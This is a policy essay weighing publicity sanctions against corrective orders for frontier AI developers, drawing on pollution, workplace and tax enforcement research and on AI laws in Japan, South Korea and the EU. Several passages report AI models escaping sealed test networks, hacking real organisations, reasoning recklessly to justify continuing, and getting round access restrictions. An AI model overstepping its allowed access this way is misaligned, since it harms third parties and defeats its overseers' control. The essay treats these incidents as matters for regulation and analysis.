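# Naming and Shaming versus Corrective Orders as Enforcement Tools for AI Developers

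## Publicity sanctions, corrective orders and repeat failures

When an AI company has a safety failure, a public authority can publish the company's name and an account of what went wrong, known as naming and shaming. It can also order the company to find and fix the cause. Regulators of pollution, workplaces, food and medicines have long used both tools, and governments that now supervise AI developers have to decide how much to rely on each.

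An invented case shows how publicity sanctions and corrective orders differ. Tarnside is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, it tests how well the model can hack. Its engineers place the model in a network they believe is sealed, tell it that everything it can reach is a simulation, and ask it to break into a made-up company. But a contractor has left the network connected to the internet. The model finds a real company with a similar name, guesses a weak password and copies several hundred customer records. Tarnside discovers this three weeks later and tells the authority.

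Suppose the authority publishes a notice that names Tarnside, describes the break-in and calls the testing careless. Reporters cover the story, a bank that was about to sign a contract asks awkward questions, and engineers at rival developers check their own test networks. The notice does not require Tarnside to change anything. Its managers may rebuild the testing programme to avoid going through the same thing again, but they may equally well hire a communications firm or hesitate to report the next incident to the authority.

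Suppose the authority orders a repair instead. Within thirty days, Tarnside must find out how the connection came to be open and why nobody noticed. Within ninety days, it must close the gap and let an outside engineer try to reach the internet from every test network it runs. The public and Tarnside's rivals may hear nothing of this, even though one rival uses the same contractor. The repair also depends on a correct diagnosis. If part of the problem was a model that ignores signs that its target is real, Tarnside could pass the inspection and still have another break-in.

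This invented case closely resembles real events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models, which had been told they had no internet access, got online through a misconfigured test environment and broke into the systems of three real organisations.

### The two tools and their neighbours

A publicity sanction is an official or organised publication of a named firm's failure or rating, meant to change that firm's conduct or the conduct of others. The purpose is essential to the definition. Van Erp, in *Shaming and Compliance*, describes naming and shaming as exposing an offender to public disapproval to embarrass it into improving, and distinguishes this from publication that only informs citizens about what government does. American administrative law has long made this distinction. Gellhorn (1973)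 separated the publicity that agencies use to inform and warn from the publicity they use as a sanction. In the same year, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, defined adverse publicity as agency statements that invite public attention and may harm the people they identify, which excluded merely opening records to the public. According to its *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973), some agencies already used such statements as their primary method of enforcement.

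A corrective order is a binding instruction to remedy a failure and its cause, usually with a deadline and a check that the firm has done the work. It is called a consent order if the firm has agreed the terms with the authority, often to end a case. British law on corporate manslaughter gives an unusually clear example. Under the provisions headed *Remedial orders and publicity orders* (2008), a court that convicts an organisation can require it to remedy both the breach and any deficiency in its safety policies, systems or practices that the breach seems to indicate. The court must set a deadline and may demand evidence that the work is complete. An organisation that does not comply commits a further offence.

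Several other measures resemble these two but work differently. A fine takes money but leaves the firm to decide what, if anything, to change. A product ban, while in force, stops the harm even if no one finds out what caused it. A routine disclosure duty applies to every firm in an industry, including those that have had no failure, though in practice disclosure and shaming overlap. Van Erp notes that food inspectors published restaurant scores to help customers choose, and the media then turned them into lists of "filthy restaurants".

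Private ratings are the most borderline case of a publicity sanction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such a grade can hurt a company's reputation just as an official notice can, but the institute, a non-profit, has no power to inspect the companies or issue orders if they ignore it. Private ratings are therefore evidence of what reputational pressure can do, but weaker evidence of what an authority could do with the same information.

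Most measures combine the two tools. A British court that makes a remedial order can also make a publicity order, which requires the organisation to publicise its conviction and may require it to publicise the terms of the remedial order. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration alleges significant violations and asks for correction in formal warning letters, which it posts online. The legal scholar Sharon Yadin counts these postings as shaming in *Should Regulators Shame Companies into Compliance?*, published in The Regulatory Review. She also quotes a news release in which the federal workplace-safety agency condemned a named company's record after its tenth inspection since 2011, which also led to nearly $2 million in fines. If that company's record later improved, the condemnation, the fines and the inspections would all be possible causes.

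### Specific and general deterrence

Economists call a sanction's effect on the firm that receives it "specific deterrence" and its effect on firms that only hear about it "general deterrence". In the invented case, specific deterrence is whatever Tarnside does differently, and general deterrence is the rival engineers checking their own networks.

The second effect, on firms that were not sanctioned, can be the larger one. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a study he and a colleague did of 217 pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut the rate of water-pollution violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year and by about 27 per cent in the second. Nearly all of the first-year reduction came from mills that had not been fined, because each of them responded almost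 as strongly as the mill that had. The study covered fines, so its results do not apply directly to publicity, but they show that research can miss most of a sanction's effect if it looks only at the sanctioned firm.

General deterrence works only if other firms find out about an enforcement action, so a quiet corrective order gives up most of that deterrence. But an order can prevent failures without deterring anybody. Once Tarnside's engineers have closed the connection, it stays closed whether or not the managers fear the authority. Publicity prevents failures only if somebody at the company, or at another company, decides to act on it.

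Slovenia's experience with tax debtors suggests that the threat of being named can be a much stronger deterrent than being named. The government announced that it would publish the names of businesses and self-employed people who owed more than 5,000 euros in tax. Van Erp reports that taxpayers cut their debts by 8.5 per cent before the first list came out. Yet 96 per cent of the businesses on the first list were also on the second. However, those who could easily pay had probably done so before the first list appeared, leaving it full of businesses that could not pay even under public pressure.

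Researchers define these terms differently. A summary from AWCBC, the association of Canada's workers' compensation boards, covers 43 studies of workplace safety and concludes that specific deterrence works much better than general deterrence. In that summary, "specific" means inspections that end in a penalty, and "general" means the mere possibility of an inspection. The finding is about whether inspectors impose penalties, so it does not contradict the result from the pulp mills.

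### Why repeat failures are hard to count

The obvious test of either tool is whether it prevents repeat failures, meaning later failures at the same firm with the same underlying cause, whether or not the firm broke a rule. Hardly any researchers have measured these directly. Shimshack found the research on repeat offenders "very limited", and that research counted repeated breaches of law.

Breaches of law and safety failures can occur separately. A factory that files a form late has committed a violation but hurt nobody. The reverse may be true of a current case in Europe. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic because AI agents at both companies broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. The EU's AI Act exempts research, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar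 with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the law reaches that far. If it does not, a model can break into a real company's servers without its developer violating the Act.

Whether a failure counts as a repeat also depends on how the cause of the earlier one was diagnosed. In July 2026 Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. About six weeks later, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning in the models' training and could not identify a single one. If a Claude model did something reckless in a perfectly sealed network next year, that would be a new kind of failure under the July diagnosis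 but a repeat under the September one.

Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks, and a developer that searched none of its transcripts would have none to report. In July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing. In August its staff found transcripts that the first search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

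The number of such cases depends on how severe a case must be to count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further behaviour that the company considered significantly less severe, such as getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request, which makes it harder for outsiders to match the cases against other records.

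The date a failure is announced can be a poor guide to when it happened. Irregular, the contractor behind Anthropic's test environments, says that breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all one issue, and that it told the four companies in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they disclosed separately over about seven weeks, with Google last. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) likewise shows other AI companies coming forward with incidents of their own after OpenAI had done so. Plotted by date, these announcements would look like a sudden wave of failures in the late summer of 2026, but they show when companies disclosed the failures, some of which were months old.

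### Safety or silence

For these reasons a comparison of the two tools needs two outcomes. One is recurrence: does the same failure happen again? The other is reporting: does the company go on telling anyone about its failures? The second matters for its own sake, because other developers can learn from a report, and it matters for the first because reports are usually the only data there are. A simple product connects them:

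reported incidents = failures × share the company detects × share of those it reports

Suppose Tarnside has twenty failures in a year, detects half of them and reports 80 per cent of those it detects, so the authority receives eight reports. The authority then names Tarnside in public, and the next year it receives four. The number of failures may have halved, or there may have been twenty again, with the company reporting only 40 per cent of those it detected. The authority cannot tell which happened from the number of reports alone.

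Reports can also rise when failures fall. Suppose an order to improve monitoring had cut failures to twelve and raised the share detected to 90 per cent. At the old reporting rate, the authority would get about nine reports, one more than before, even though the company had become a good deal safer.

Pollution regulators have faced this problem. One study in Shimshack's review found that serious hazardous-waste violations fell in states that spent more on environmental programmes, while record-keeping violations rose. The facilities may have become cleaner or, as Shimshack points out, they may have stopped reporting their own violations. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, conclude more generally that a system built to learn from voluntary reports will fail if the prospect of fines deters people from making them. The new laws requiring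 AI developers to report incidents face the same difficulty. A change in the number of reports is much easier to interpret when there is outside evidence of how much goes unreported. In American aviation, for instance, an estimated 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the official reporting systems.

### Two ways to compare firms

Even with accurate counts, a firm's improvement after a sanction does not show that the sanction worked. Authorities tend to act after an unusually bad year, and such a year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the authority does. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the sanction, and most of the stronger studies do this in one of two ways.

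One way to measure the effect of naming is to compare firms just above and just below a cutoff. If an authority names every company that scores under 60 on an inspection, a company with 59 and a company with 61 are probably much alike, and luck may have decided which one was named. A later difference between them is then good evidence of what naming did. A well-known study of press releases about workplace-safety fines uses this method, because officials issued the releases only for fines above a set amount. The method reveals little about companies far from the cutoff, and it understates the effect if the company with 61 also improves for fear of being named.

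In 2016, researchers ranked American financial firms by the share of their advisers who had misconduct records. They published the names of the twenty worst firms and withheld the next twenty. Only the published group had lower misconduct rates in 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *'Naming and Shaming' Discourages Advisor Misconduct* (2025). This suggests that naming firms reduced misconduct, but it isn't a clean test. Although firms just above and below the cutoff were nearly interchangeable, the published group as a whole had worse records and therefore more room to improve.

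The other way to estimate the effect of corrective orders is to compare changes over time between a treated group and an untreated one. Suppose incidents at companies under corrective orders fall from ten a year to six, while incidents at similar companies without orders fall from ten to eight. A drop of two would then have been expected without the orders, and we can attribute the remaining drop of two to them, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is the method's weak point, and nobody can check it directly, so researchers usually look at whether the two groups followed the same trend in the years before the orders.

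Norway's income-tax records had long been public, and in some places local clubs sold printed lists of what residents paid. In 2001 the records went online in searchable form. According to van Erp, business owners' reported income rose by an average of 3 per cent, and compliance rose more in municipalities where the paper lists had not circulated widely. Places where the lists were already common served as the comparison group, because the website changed less there.

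Both methods work best with many firms, and both need some firms that the sanction did not affect. There are few frontier developers, and they watch one another closely. For example, OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic had started searching its own records by 23 July.

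## The case for naming companies

The best-known argument for publicity comes from *Other People's Money* (1913) by Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who later became a Supreme Court justice. He wrote that sunlight "is said to be the best of disinfectants", and people who favour naming companies still quote him. Brandeis was writing about the commissions that investment bankers took for selling shares and bonds. He wanted every prospectus and advertisement to state these commissions in large type, with no legal cap on them, because he expected investors to refuse to buy if they saw an excessive one. That spring the British public had bought only about 10 per cent of nine new issues, and a London newspaper blamed resentment of the underwriters' profits.

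Brandeis's famous line leaves out his condition that the facts be "actually brought home to the investor". He thought it almost useless just to file them with an official. An earlier British disclosure law had largely failed, in part because it required only such a filing. Brandeis was also proposing a routine disclosure duty rather than a publicity sanction.

David Michaels, who ran the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety agency, argued for naming offenders. In his 2010 vision statement, quoted in Safety+Health's *Does ‘shaming’ employers work?*, he said that "regulation by shaming" might sometimes be the most effective way to remove life-threatening hazards and that "we will not hesitate to publicize the names of violators". In 2009, OSHA began to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, and it continued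 until it dropped the policy in 2017. Michaels hoped the releases would educate and deter other companies in the same industry and area, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

### Why an authority would choose publicity

Publicity is a cheap way to extend the reach of a small number of inspectors. The United States had fewer than 2,500 workplace safety inspectors, including state inspectors, for 130 million workers, according to ISHN's *Lack of regulations...can lead to loss of jobs*. A press release after an inspection costs almost nothing, and Johnson (2022) estimated in *Regulation by Shaming* that one release deterred as many violations as more than 200 inspections. Publicity can also be faster than a corrective order, because an authority can say what happened before it has diagnosed the cause that an order would have to fix.

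The saving matters less for frontier AI. There are so few frontier developers that a small team could inspect all of them, if the authority could hire people who understood the systems.

Publicity could also change the behaviour of firms that no inspector has visited, and Johnson gives two economic reasons why. Some employers may not realise that they could be fined, and a press release alerts them to the risk. Others see little point in paying for safety that workers and customers cannot observe, and a press release gives them reason to worry that their own violations could be made public. Naming only the worst offenders makes the message more striking and newspapers more likely to print it.

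AI developers may learn from a public notice that they share a problem with a rival. In the invented case, a notice about Tarnside would alert the rival that uses the same contractor. A confidential warning, such as the one Irregular says it gave to four AI companies, could do that too, but naming companies also puts pressure on them to act.

That pressure is most useful where legal fines are small. ISHN reported that Michaels saw small penalties as one of OSHA's handicaps. Suppose the largest fine Tarnside can face is $1 million. If a public notice makes the bank 10 percentage points less likely to sign a contract worth $50 million, Tarnside's expected loss is $5 million, five times the fine. If the law allowed a fine of $20 million, the expected loss from the same notice would be only a quarter of the fine.

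### Japan's law without fines or orders

A government can name a company even if it has no power to punish it. *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz* (Jiji Press, January 2025) reported that Japanese officials were planning a bill with no penalties. The bill would let the government investigate malicious uses of AI, give guidance to the businesses responsible and then announce their names. The news agency's Japanese report, *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025), added that officials had left out improvement orders. Naming would therefore have been the heaviest measure in the bill.

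Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in 2025, does not mention naming companies (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology*, 2025). Under Article 16, the government analyses cases in which AI research or use for a wrongful purpose or by an inappropriate method has infringed citizens' rights and interests. It then gives guidance and advice, provides information or takes "other necessary measures". Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate, but the Act sets no fine for those that refuse.

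Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, by a partner at a law firm, states that the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations, if it thinks this necessary. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the Act does not clearly define "other necessary measures" and that the guidelines issued under it in December 2025 do not mention the naming measures that the media had reported. Neither account mentions a company that the government has named under the Act. The powers may change, since the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) promises quicker studies under Article 16 and a continuous review of the Act.

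Even so, the Act is suited to regulating frontier developers in two respects. First, Article 16 covers research as well as use, so it could apply to a break-in during testing, whereas lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act reaches that far. Second, according to Chambers, parliamentary discussions showed that lawmakers expect the Act to apply to foreign companies. Japan might struggle to enforce a repair order against a laboratory in California, but it can publish the laboratory's name without anybody's cooperation. But if the laboratory then does nothing, the government has no obvious next step under the Act.

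### Who would put pressure on an AI developer

A bad reputation harms a company only when somebody acts on it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) traces how this happens in eighteen policies of "targeted transparency", which are laws that compel organisations to disclose particular facts for a particular purpose, such as making cars safer. It describes an "action cycle" in which people see and understand the information and change what they buy or do. The organisation then notices and responds in a way that reduces the risk.

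Fung and colleagues say a policy has effects as soon as people change their behaviour, but is effective only if the organisation's response significantly advances the policy's aim. If the bank left Tarnside and Tarnside hired a communications firm to win it back, the notice would have had effects without being effective.

The three researchers began as sceptics but became what they call pragmatists, because some of the policies they studied had failed expensively and others had clearly worked. To work, a policy had to provide information that was useful to the people who received it, fit the way they already made decisions, and was easy to understand. The policies mostly required disclosure from whole industries, so they are better evidence about how publicity reaches people than about what shaming achieves.

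Consumers probably put the least pressure on AI developers, even though they are the obvious audience for naming a company. They can see some failures for themselves. In January 2026, for example, users of X could see the sexualised images of real people that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing. But a failure inside a test network doesn't change what users see. Tarnside's chatbot works as well after the break-in as it did before, and the people whose records the model copied may never have used it, so somebody who wants help with an essay has little selfish reason to care. If news of the break-in reached half of Tarnside's users, a fifth of those understood it and a tenth of that group switched to a rival, Tarnside would lose 1 per cent of its users.

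Even people who do care may not know what to do. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government introduced a colour-coded scale of terrorist threats, which Fung and colleagues count as a notorious failure. Changes in the colour left millions of people unsure how to protect themselves, and comedians mocked the scale. A notice that a model has "escaped its sandbox" could easily get the same reception.

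Business customers are better placed to act on a public notice. A bank that buys AI systems has staff who check suppliers, and they can ask the developer about the notice before the bank signs. Businesses also care about security for their own sake. But they may have no better supplier to switch to. Fung and colleagues observe that a restaurant grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant. Frontier AI has more than one supplier, but a bank that wanted to avoid every developer Irregular warned would have had to rule out Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Naming gives customers a reason to switch only if it distinguishes worse developers from better ones.

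Brandeis meant his remedy for investors, and it gave them information that directly affected the value of what they were buying. A safety failure may not affect a developer's value so directly. Investors have reason to worry if the failure threatens sales or is likely to bring new regulation, but they might also see a model's break-in as a sign of its capability. Naming the developer would then do little to raise its cost of capital, and could even lower it.

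Staff can see things outsiders cannot, but they need some power to act on them. American employers have to post data sheets about hazardous chemicals, but one study cited by Fung and colleagues found that workers understood only about 60 per cent of the contents. Many also found it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use different chemicals. Johnson, by contrast, found that OSHA's press releases had a much larger effect in areas where unions were strong, and he suggests that workers with enough power can use publicity. AI engineers can understand a report about a test network, and rival developers are keen to hire them, so they may be the audience managers most want to keep. This extrapolates, however, from unionised workplaces to a very different kind of employer.

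Naming a company may lead legislators to change the law, even if no customer leaves. In *The Use of Publicity as a Criminal Sanction Against Business Corporations*, Fisse argued that official publicity should aim to lower a company's prestige and prompt government to intervene, rather than to cost the company money. On this view, an authority that cannot order Tarnside to repair its test networks might publish the failure in the hope that parliament will give it that power. This is slow, though, and the networks could stay open while parliament debated the bill.

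These audiences usually depend on somebody to explain the failure to them. Johnson found larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers, which were more likely than the New York Times to cover a local employer's violations. Frontier developers get plenty of national coverage, so people would probably read an official notice, but it would also compete with everything else reporters write about those companies.

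*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), which advocates transparency, advises governments to look for another tool when experts have not agreed on how to measure a risk, when nobody can explain it clearly to the public, or when the agency cannot run a disclosure system properly. It adds that standards may be more useful when the aim is to get companies to adopt a specific safety practice. Closing a gap in a test network is such a practice, so the invented notice about Tarnside looks more promising as a way to make managers take safety seriously in general than as a way to get that gap closed.

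### Managers who act before anyone else does

The prospect of bad publicity is sometimes enough to change how managers act. Weil and colleagues note that when American law required chemical companies to disclose their toxic pollution, some of them began to cut it before the public or the press had reacted. This is the most hopeful version of the argument for naming AI companies, because it can work even if consumers don't understand what is disclosed.

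Interviews suggest that executives strongly dislike bad publicity about their companies. Fisse and Braithwaite (1983), in *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders*, studied 17 transnational corporations that had been through publicity crises over alleged harmful behaviour. Only a few suffered financially, but executives described lost prestige for themselves and the company, falling morale, distraction from their work and humiliation in the witness box. They regarded these as real harms and as a reason to reform. Every case produced some worthwhile reform, although courts convicted the company in only five.

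These cases count against the simplest form of the claim that reputational losses exceed fines, since most of the companies lost little money. They offer suggestive evidence at best for a different claim, that executives will change a company to escape embarrassment. Fisse and Braithwaite chose companies that had already had a crisis, relied mainly on what people there told them, and did not compare them with similar companies that had no crisis. Some of the executives had also faced courts or official inquiries, which can be frightening even without press coverage. Many of the companies made piecemeal changes rather than thorough ones. Tarnside, for example, might appoint a new head of safety but keep using the same contractor.

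Fisse and Braithwaite wanted the state to use publicity more deliberately. They recommended that courts be able to order publicity for an offence, and that courts require convicted companies to disclose what they had reformed and whom they had disciplined. These disclosures would show the public whether a company had done anything about the problem, which an ordinary press release does not.

### Is it fair to name a company?

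Employers have long complained that shaming punishes them without a trial. Hobbs told a US House committee that employers had borne the brunt of OSHA's "regulation by shaming" and described their relationship with the agency as adversarial. The timing of OSHA's releases gives the complaint some force. The release that Safety+Health discussed, about a Pennsylvania duct manufacturer, concerned alleged violations and $822,000 in fines that were still only proposed.

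In February 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises Britain's financial firms, proposed to announce investigations and name the firms involved whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. Its existing policy allowed such announcements only in exceptional circumstances. The industry objected that an announcement could badly damage a firm that turned out to have done nothing wrong. In March 2025 the authority abandoned the proposal and kept the exceptional circumstances test.

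The objection is strongest against naming a firm under investigation, which was the issue in the British retreat. It is much weaker once an authority has established the facts and given the firm a chance to reply, but waiting until then gives up much of the speed that made publicity attractive. With AI the wait may be long, because causes can be hard to establish, as Anthropic's revised diagnosis showed.

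An authority could publish the bare facts immediately and withhold judgement about blame. This would warn other developers early, although readers might well assign blame themselves. By the time the authority could assign blame fairly, it would often know enough about the cause to order a repair.

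## The case for ordering companies to fix the cause

Public shaming can give managers a reason to change, but it doesn't specify what to change or require anyone to check whether they did. Suppose Tarnside could hire a communications firm for $300,000 or rebuild its test networks for $2 million. Managers who care only about the company's reputation will choose whichever restores more of it for the money, and outsiders who can't see inside the test networks will struggle to tell whether they were rebuilt. Under a corrective order, Tarnside can still hire the communications firm, but the case stays open until somebody has verified the repair.

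Shaming also works by influencing what companies choose to do, but many failures are unintentional. Tarnside's engineers did not know the network connection was open, so a greater fear of embarrassment would not have led them to close it. It might have made them check more often, but they would have had to guess what to check, whereas an order first requires the company to find the cause of the failure.

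A corrective order also doesn't depend on public attention. If it requires a company to close a connection in a test network, one engineer with the right to inspect the network can determine whether the connection is still open.

An order can also address a cause that several companies share, such as the one that Irregular says lay behind the breaches at four AI developers. Public notices would have embarrassed all four over a fault in one contractor's work. An authority with power over the contractor could order a single repair that protected all four developers. Without that power, it could order each developer to check the contractor's work.

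This is how an order ought to work. Evidence from industries that have used orders for longer is needed to tell whether companies under them have fewer repeat failures.

### From finding to closure

A corrective order begins with a finding, which states what the authority can prove happened. In Tarnside's case, it would cover the open connection, the copied records and the three weeks before anybody noticed. The finding should leave out causes and blame, so that Tarnside can accept it quickly and it will still be correct if the diagnosis later changes.

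The company then carries out a root cause analysis, which examines the conditions that allowed the failure as well as the event that triggered it, in this case the contractor's mistake. The investigators might find that the contract made no one responsible for confirming that the network was sealed, that the person who used to read the network's logs had moved to another team, and that the model continued after encountering signs that its target was real. If they stopped at the contractor's mistake, Tarnside could replace the contractor and have the same failure with the next one.

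Such an inquiry could go on indefinitely, because somebody also chose the contractor and somebody set the release date that rushed the work. A workable rule is for investigators to stop once they reach conditions that the company can change and that, if different, would have prevented or shortened the failure.

Tarnside next writes a corrective plan that matches each cause to a change. Closing the open connection repairs one network, but the next may have the same fault. The plan therefore also has to change how Tarnside sets up and checks all its networks. The company is best placed to write the plan because it knows its own systems. The authority approves the plan or sends it back.

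The order needs more than one deadline, because a single short one would encourage a shallow diagnosis and a single long one would let the company keep using networks that might be open. Besides the thirty days for the analysis and the ninety for the repairs, the order could give Tarnside one day to stop all hacking tests.

Someone who does not answer to the managers in charge of the networks then checks the repair. Testing more networks makes it less likely that the check will miss a remaining fault. Suppose Tarnside runs several hundred test networks and one in twenty still has an open connection. An engineer who tests 30 of them at random has about a 21 per cent chance of finding no open connections (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). If the engineer tests 90, the chance is about 1 per cent.

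The authority should close the case when it has evidence that the change worked, rather than when the plan arrives. The absence of another break-in is poor evidence if break-ins are rare. A company that averages one every two years has about a 78 per cent chance of going six months without one even if it changes nothing. The authority can learn more from something that happens often, such as how many open connections Tarnside's own checks catch.

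If Tarnside misses a deadline or fails the check, it faces a penalty for default. Unlike a fine for the break-in itself, this penalty is one Tarnside can avoid by doing the work.

### A weak order and a strong one

An order with a deadline and a penalty can still achieve little if its wording is vague. If the authority orders Tarnside to "improve safeguards" in its testing within ninety days, Tarnside could hold a training session and claim it had complied, and the authority would struggle to prove otherwise. A stronger order would specify who must do what, and how everyone will know whether it worked.

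| Part of the order | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Improve safeguards" | No test starts until a second person has confirmed that the network cannot reach the internet |
| Owner | The company | The head of model testing, by name, including for networks that contractors build |
| Test | None | An outside engineer checks every test network, and also opens some connections on purpose to see whether staff catch them |
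| Date | Within ninety days | Hacking tests stop at once; the control starts by day 60; the outside test takes place by day 90 and again before tests of each new model |
| Evidence of effect | A letter confirming that the work is complete | The outside engineer's results, and six months of records showing how many open connections staff found and how long each had been open |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. A signed checklist for every test would prove that Tarnside had introduced the control, but not that it worked. If the outside engineer opens ten connections and staff miss three, the control has failed 30 per cent of the time, even if every checklist is complete.

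Precise wording is risky because if the authority specifies the wrong control, the company has to implement it anyway. The order could reduce that risk by letting Tarnside propose a different control that passes the same test.

Even this order does not address a model that ignores signs that its target is real. Tarnside also needs a reviewer who checks records of the model's behaviour for similar cases and has the authority to halt further testing. This fix is harder to verify, because judging whether a model behaved recklessly is harder than checking whether a network is open.

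### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, relies on corrective orders to enforce its rules on "high-impact" AI. CSET's translation of the statute, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as AI that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that companies or public bodies use in listed areas, such as health care, nuclear facilities and loan assessments. Businesses that offer it must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users, keep people in charge of it and document their safety measures.

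According to Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *South Korea Trends and Developments*, a business that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $21,000, only if it fails to follow a formal corrective order from the Ministry of Science and ICT. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes the earlier stages. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach, inspect the premises and demand data. If it confirms the breach, it can order the business to stop the practice and take remedial measures. Unlike Japan's government, the Korean ministry therefore has a next step when a company ignores its advice.

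The Act handles some breaches differently. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, explains that a company can be fined straight away for failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI. If it fails to label AI-generated output, the ministry issues an order first. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, assumes instead that xAI could be fined for unlabelled images from Grok, but the law firm's account is more detailed and ties each penalty to an article of the Act.

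Article 32 is the more important provision for a frontier developer. It covers AI systems that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, use the latest technology and could affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. Their operators must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The ministry can also investigate breaches of these duties and issue corrective orders. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a 2025 opinion piece about the draft rules, Min predicted that very few models would ever meet the criteria, because the computing threshold is ten times the European one.

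It is also unclear whether the Act would cover a failure like Tarnside's. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that a lender that builds its own AI to assess loans might argue that the Act does not apply because it provides customers with loans, not AI. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang wanted the law clarified to rule out this reading. A developer could make a similar argument about a model it was still testing and had not yet offered to anyone. But Article 32 refers to a system's whole life, which suggests that testing is covered.

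The ministry has postponed most enforcement until at least January 2027, and lawyers disagree about whether this includes corrective orders. Shin & Kim list them among the measures on hold, while the American law firm Cooley describes a grace period for fines alone. According to Digital Today, the ministry's announcement on 21 January covered investigations and fines, with an exception for extreme cases such as deaths or human rights violations, and did not mention orders. Under that wording, the ministry can still issue orders, but it will seldom have grounds to do so, because an order follows a confirmed breach and the ministry is hardly investigating any. Because of the postponement, there is little evidence so far of how companies respond to orders under the Act.

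### Objections to corrective orders

Critics of corrective orders can point out that officials know far less about an AI system than the company that built it. Even the company may struggle to reconstruct a failure. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at South Korea's National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar that an AI agent can take many steps in a short time, which makes it hard to establish where something went wrong. He wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident. Without such records, a company may be unable to obey an order to find the cause.

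This objection is strong against orders in which officials design the repair themselves. It is weaker if the company makes the diagnosis and an outsider tests the result, because officials then need to know only enough to reject a bad answer. They still have to watch for answers that suit the company, since Tarnside might blame the contractor because replacing a contractor is cheaper than delaying a release. Unlike any single company, an authority can compare reports from several developers and notice that they all used the same supplier.

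Sometimes nobody can identify a single cause, as with the biased reasoning of Anthropic's models. An authority could still order the company to contain the problem, for example by making sure test networks are sealed, since that protects outsiders however the model behaves.

Officials may also order paperwork. Lee notes criticism that the Korean Act's assessments, documents and reports focus on process and do little to address whether the resulting systems are safe. An order under such a law can have the same problem. If a company breaks the law by having no risk-management plan, the obvious remedy is to write one, which the company could do without making its AI any safer. Demanding evidence that the plan improved safety helps, but only if the law lets the authority demand it.

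Companies can spend a lot of attention on working out what the rules require. 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, a Korean newspaper article, that the Act's support desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling, and that companies were still unsure what counted as high-impact AI. A company that does not know whether a duty applies to it is unlikely to have done much about the underlying risk.

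Another difficulty is that an order may apply to a model the developer has already replaced. Ninety days is a long time in AI development, and Tarnside might have replaced its model before the outside engineer arrived. Updates can also introduce new faults. Jeong asked who should be responsible if a model has no defect when the developer supplies it but acquires one through later training or an update.

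How serious this is depends on what the order covers. Retraining one model to recognise real targets may not help its successor, but a rule requiring a second person to check the network before each test would apply to every later model. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine Korean amendment bills that lawmakers introduced between late June and early August. One would similarly make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Those duties would still apply after a change of model, although a company would have to review the limits as its agents became more capable.

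The most damaging objection to the Korean version is that a company might ignore the order. Lee thinks the maximum fine would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies, and Min called it a nominal sum. If the repair costs Tarnside $2 million, a single fine of $21,000 is about 1 per cent of what it would save by doing nothing. If Tarnside were fined that amount for every day of delay, the total would exceed the cost of the repair after 96 days.

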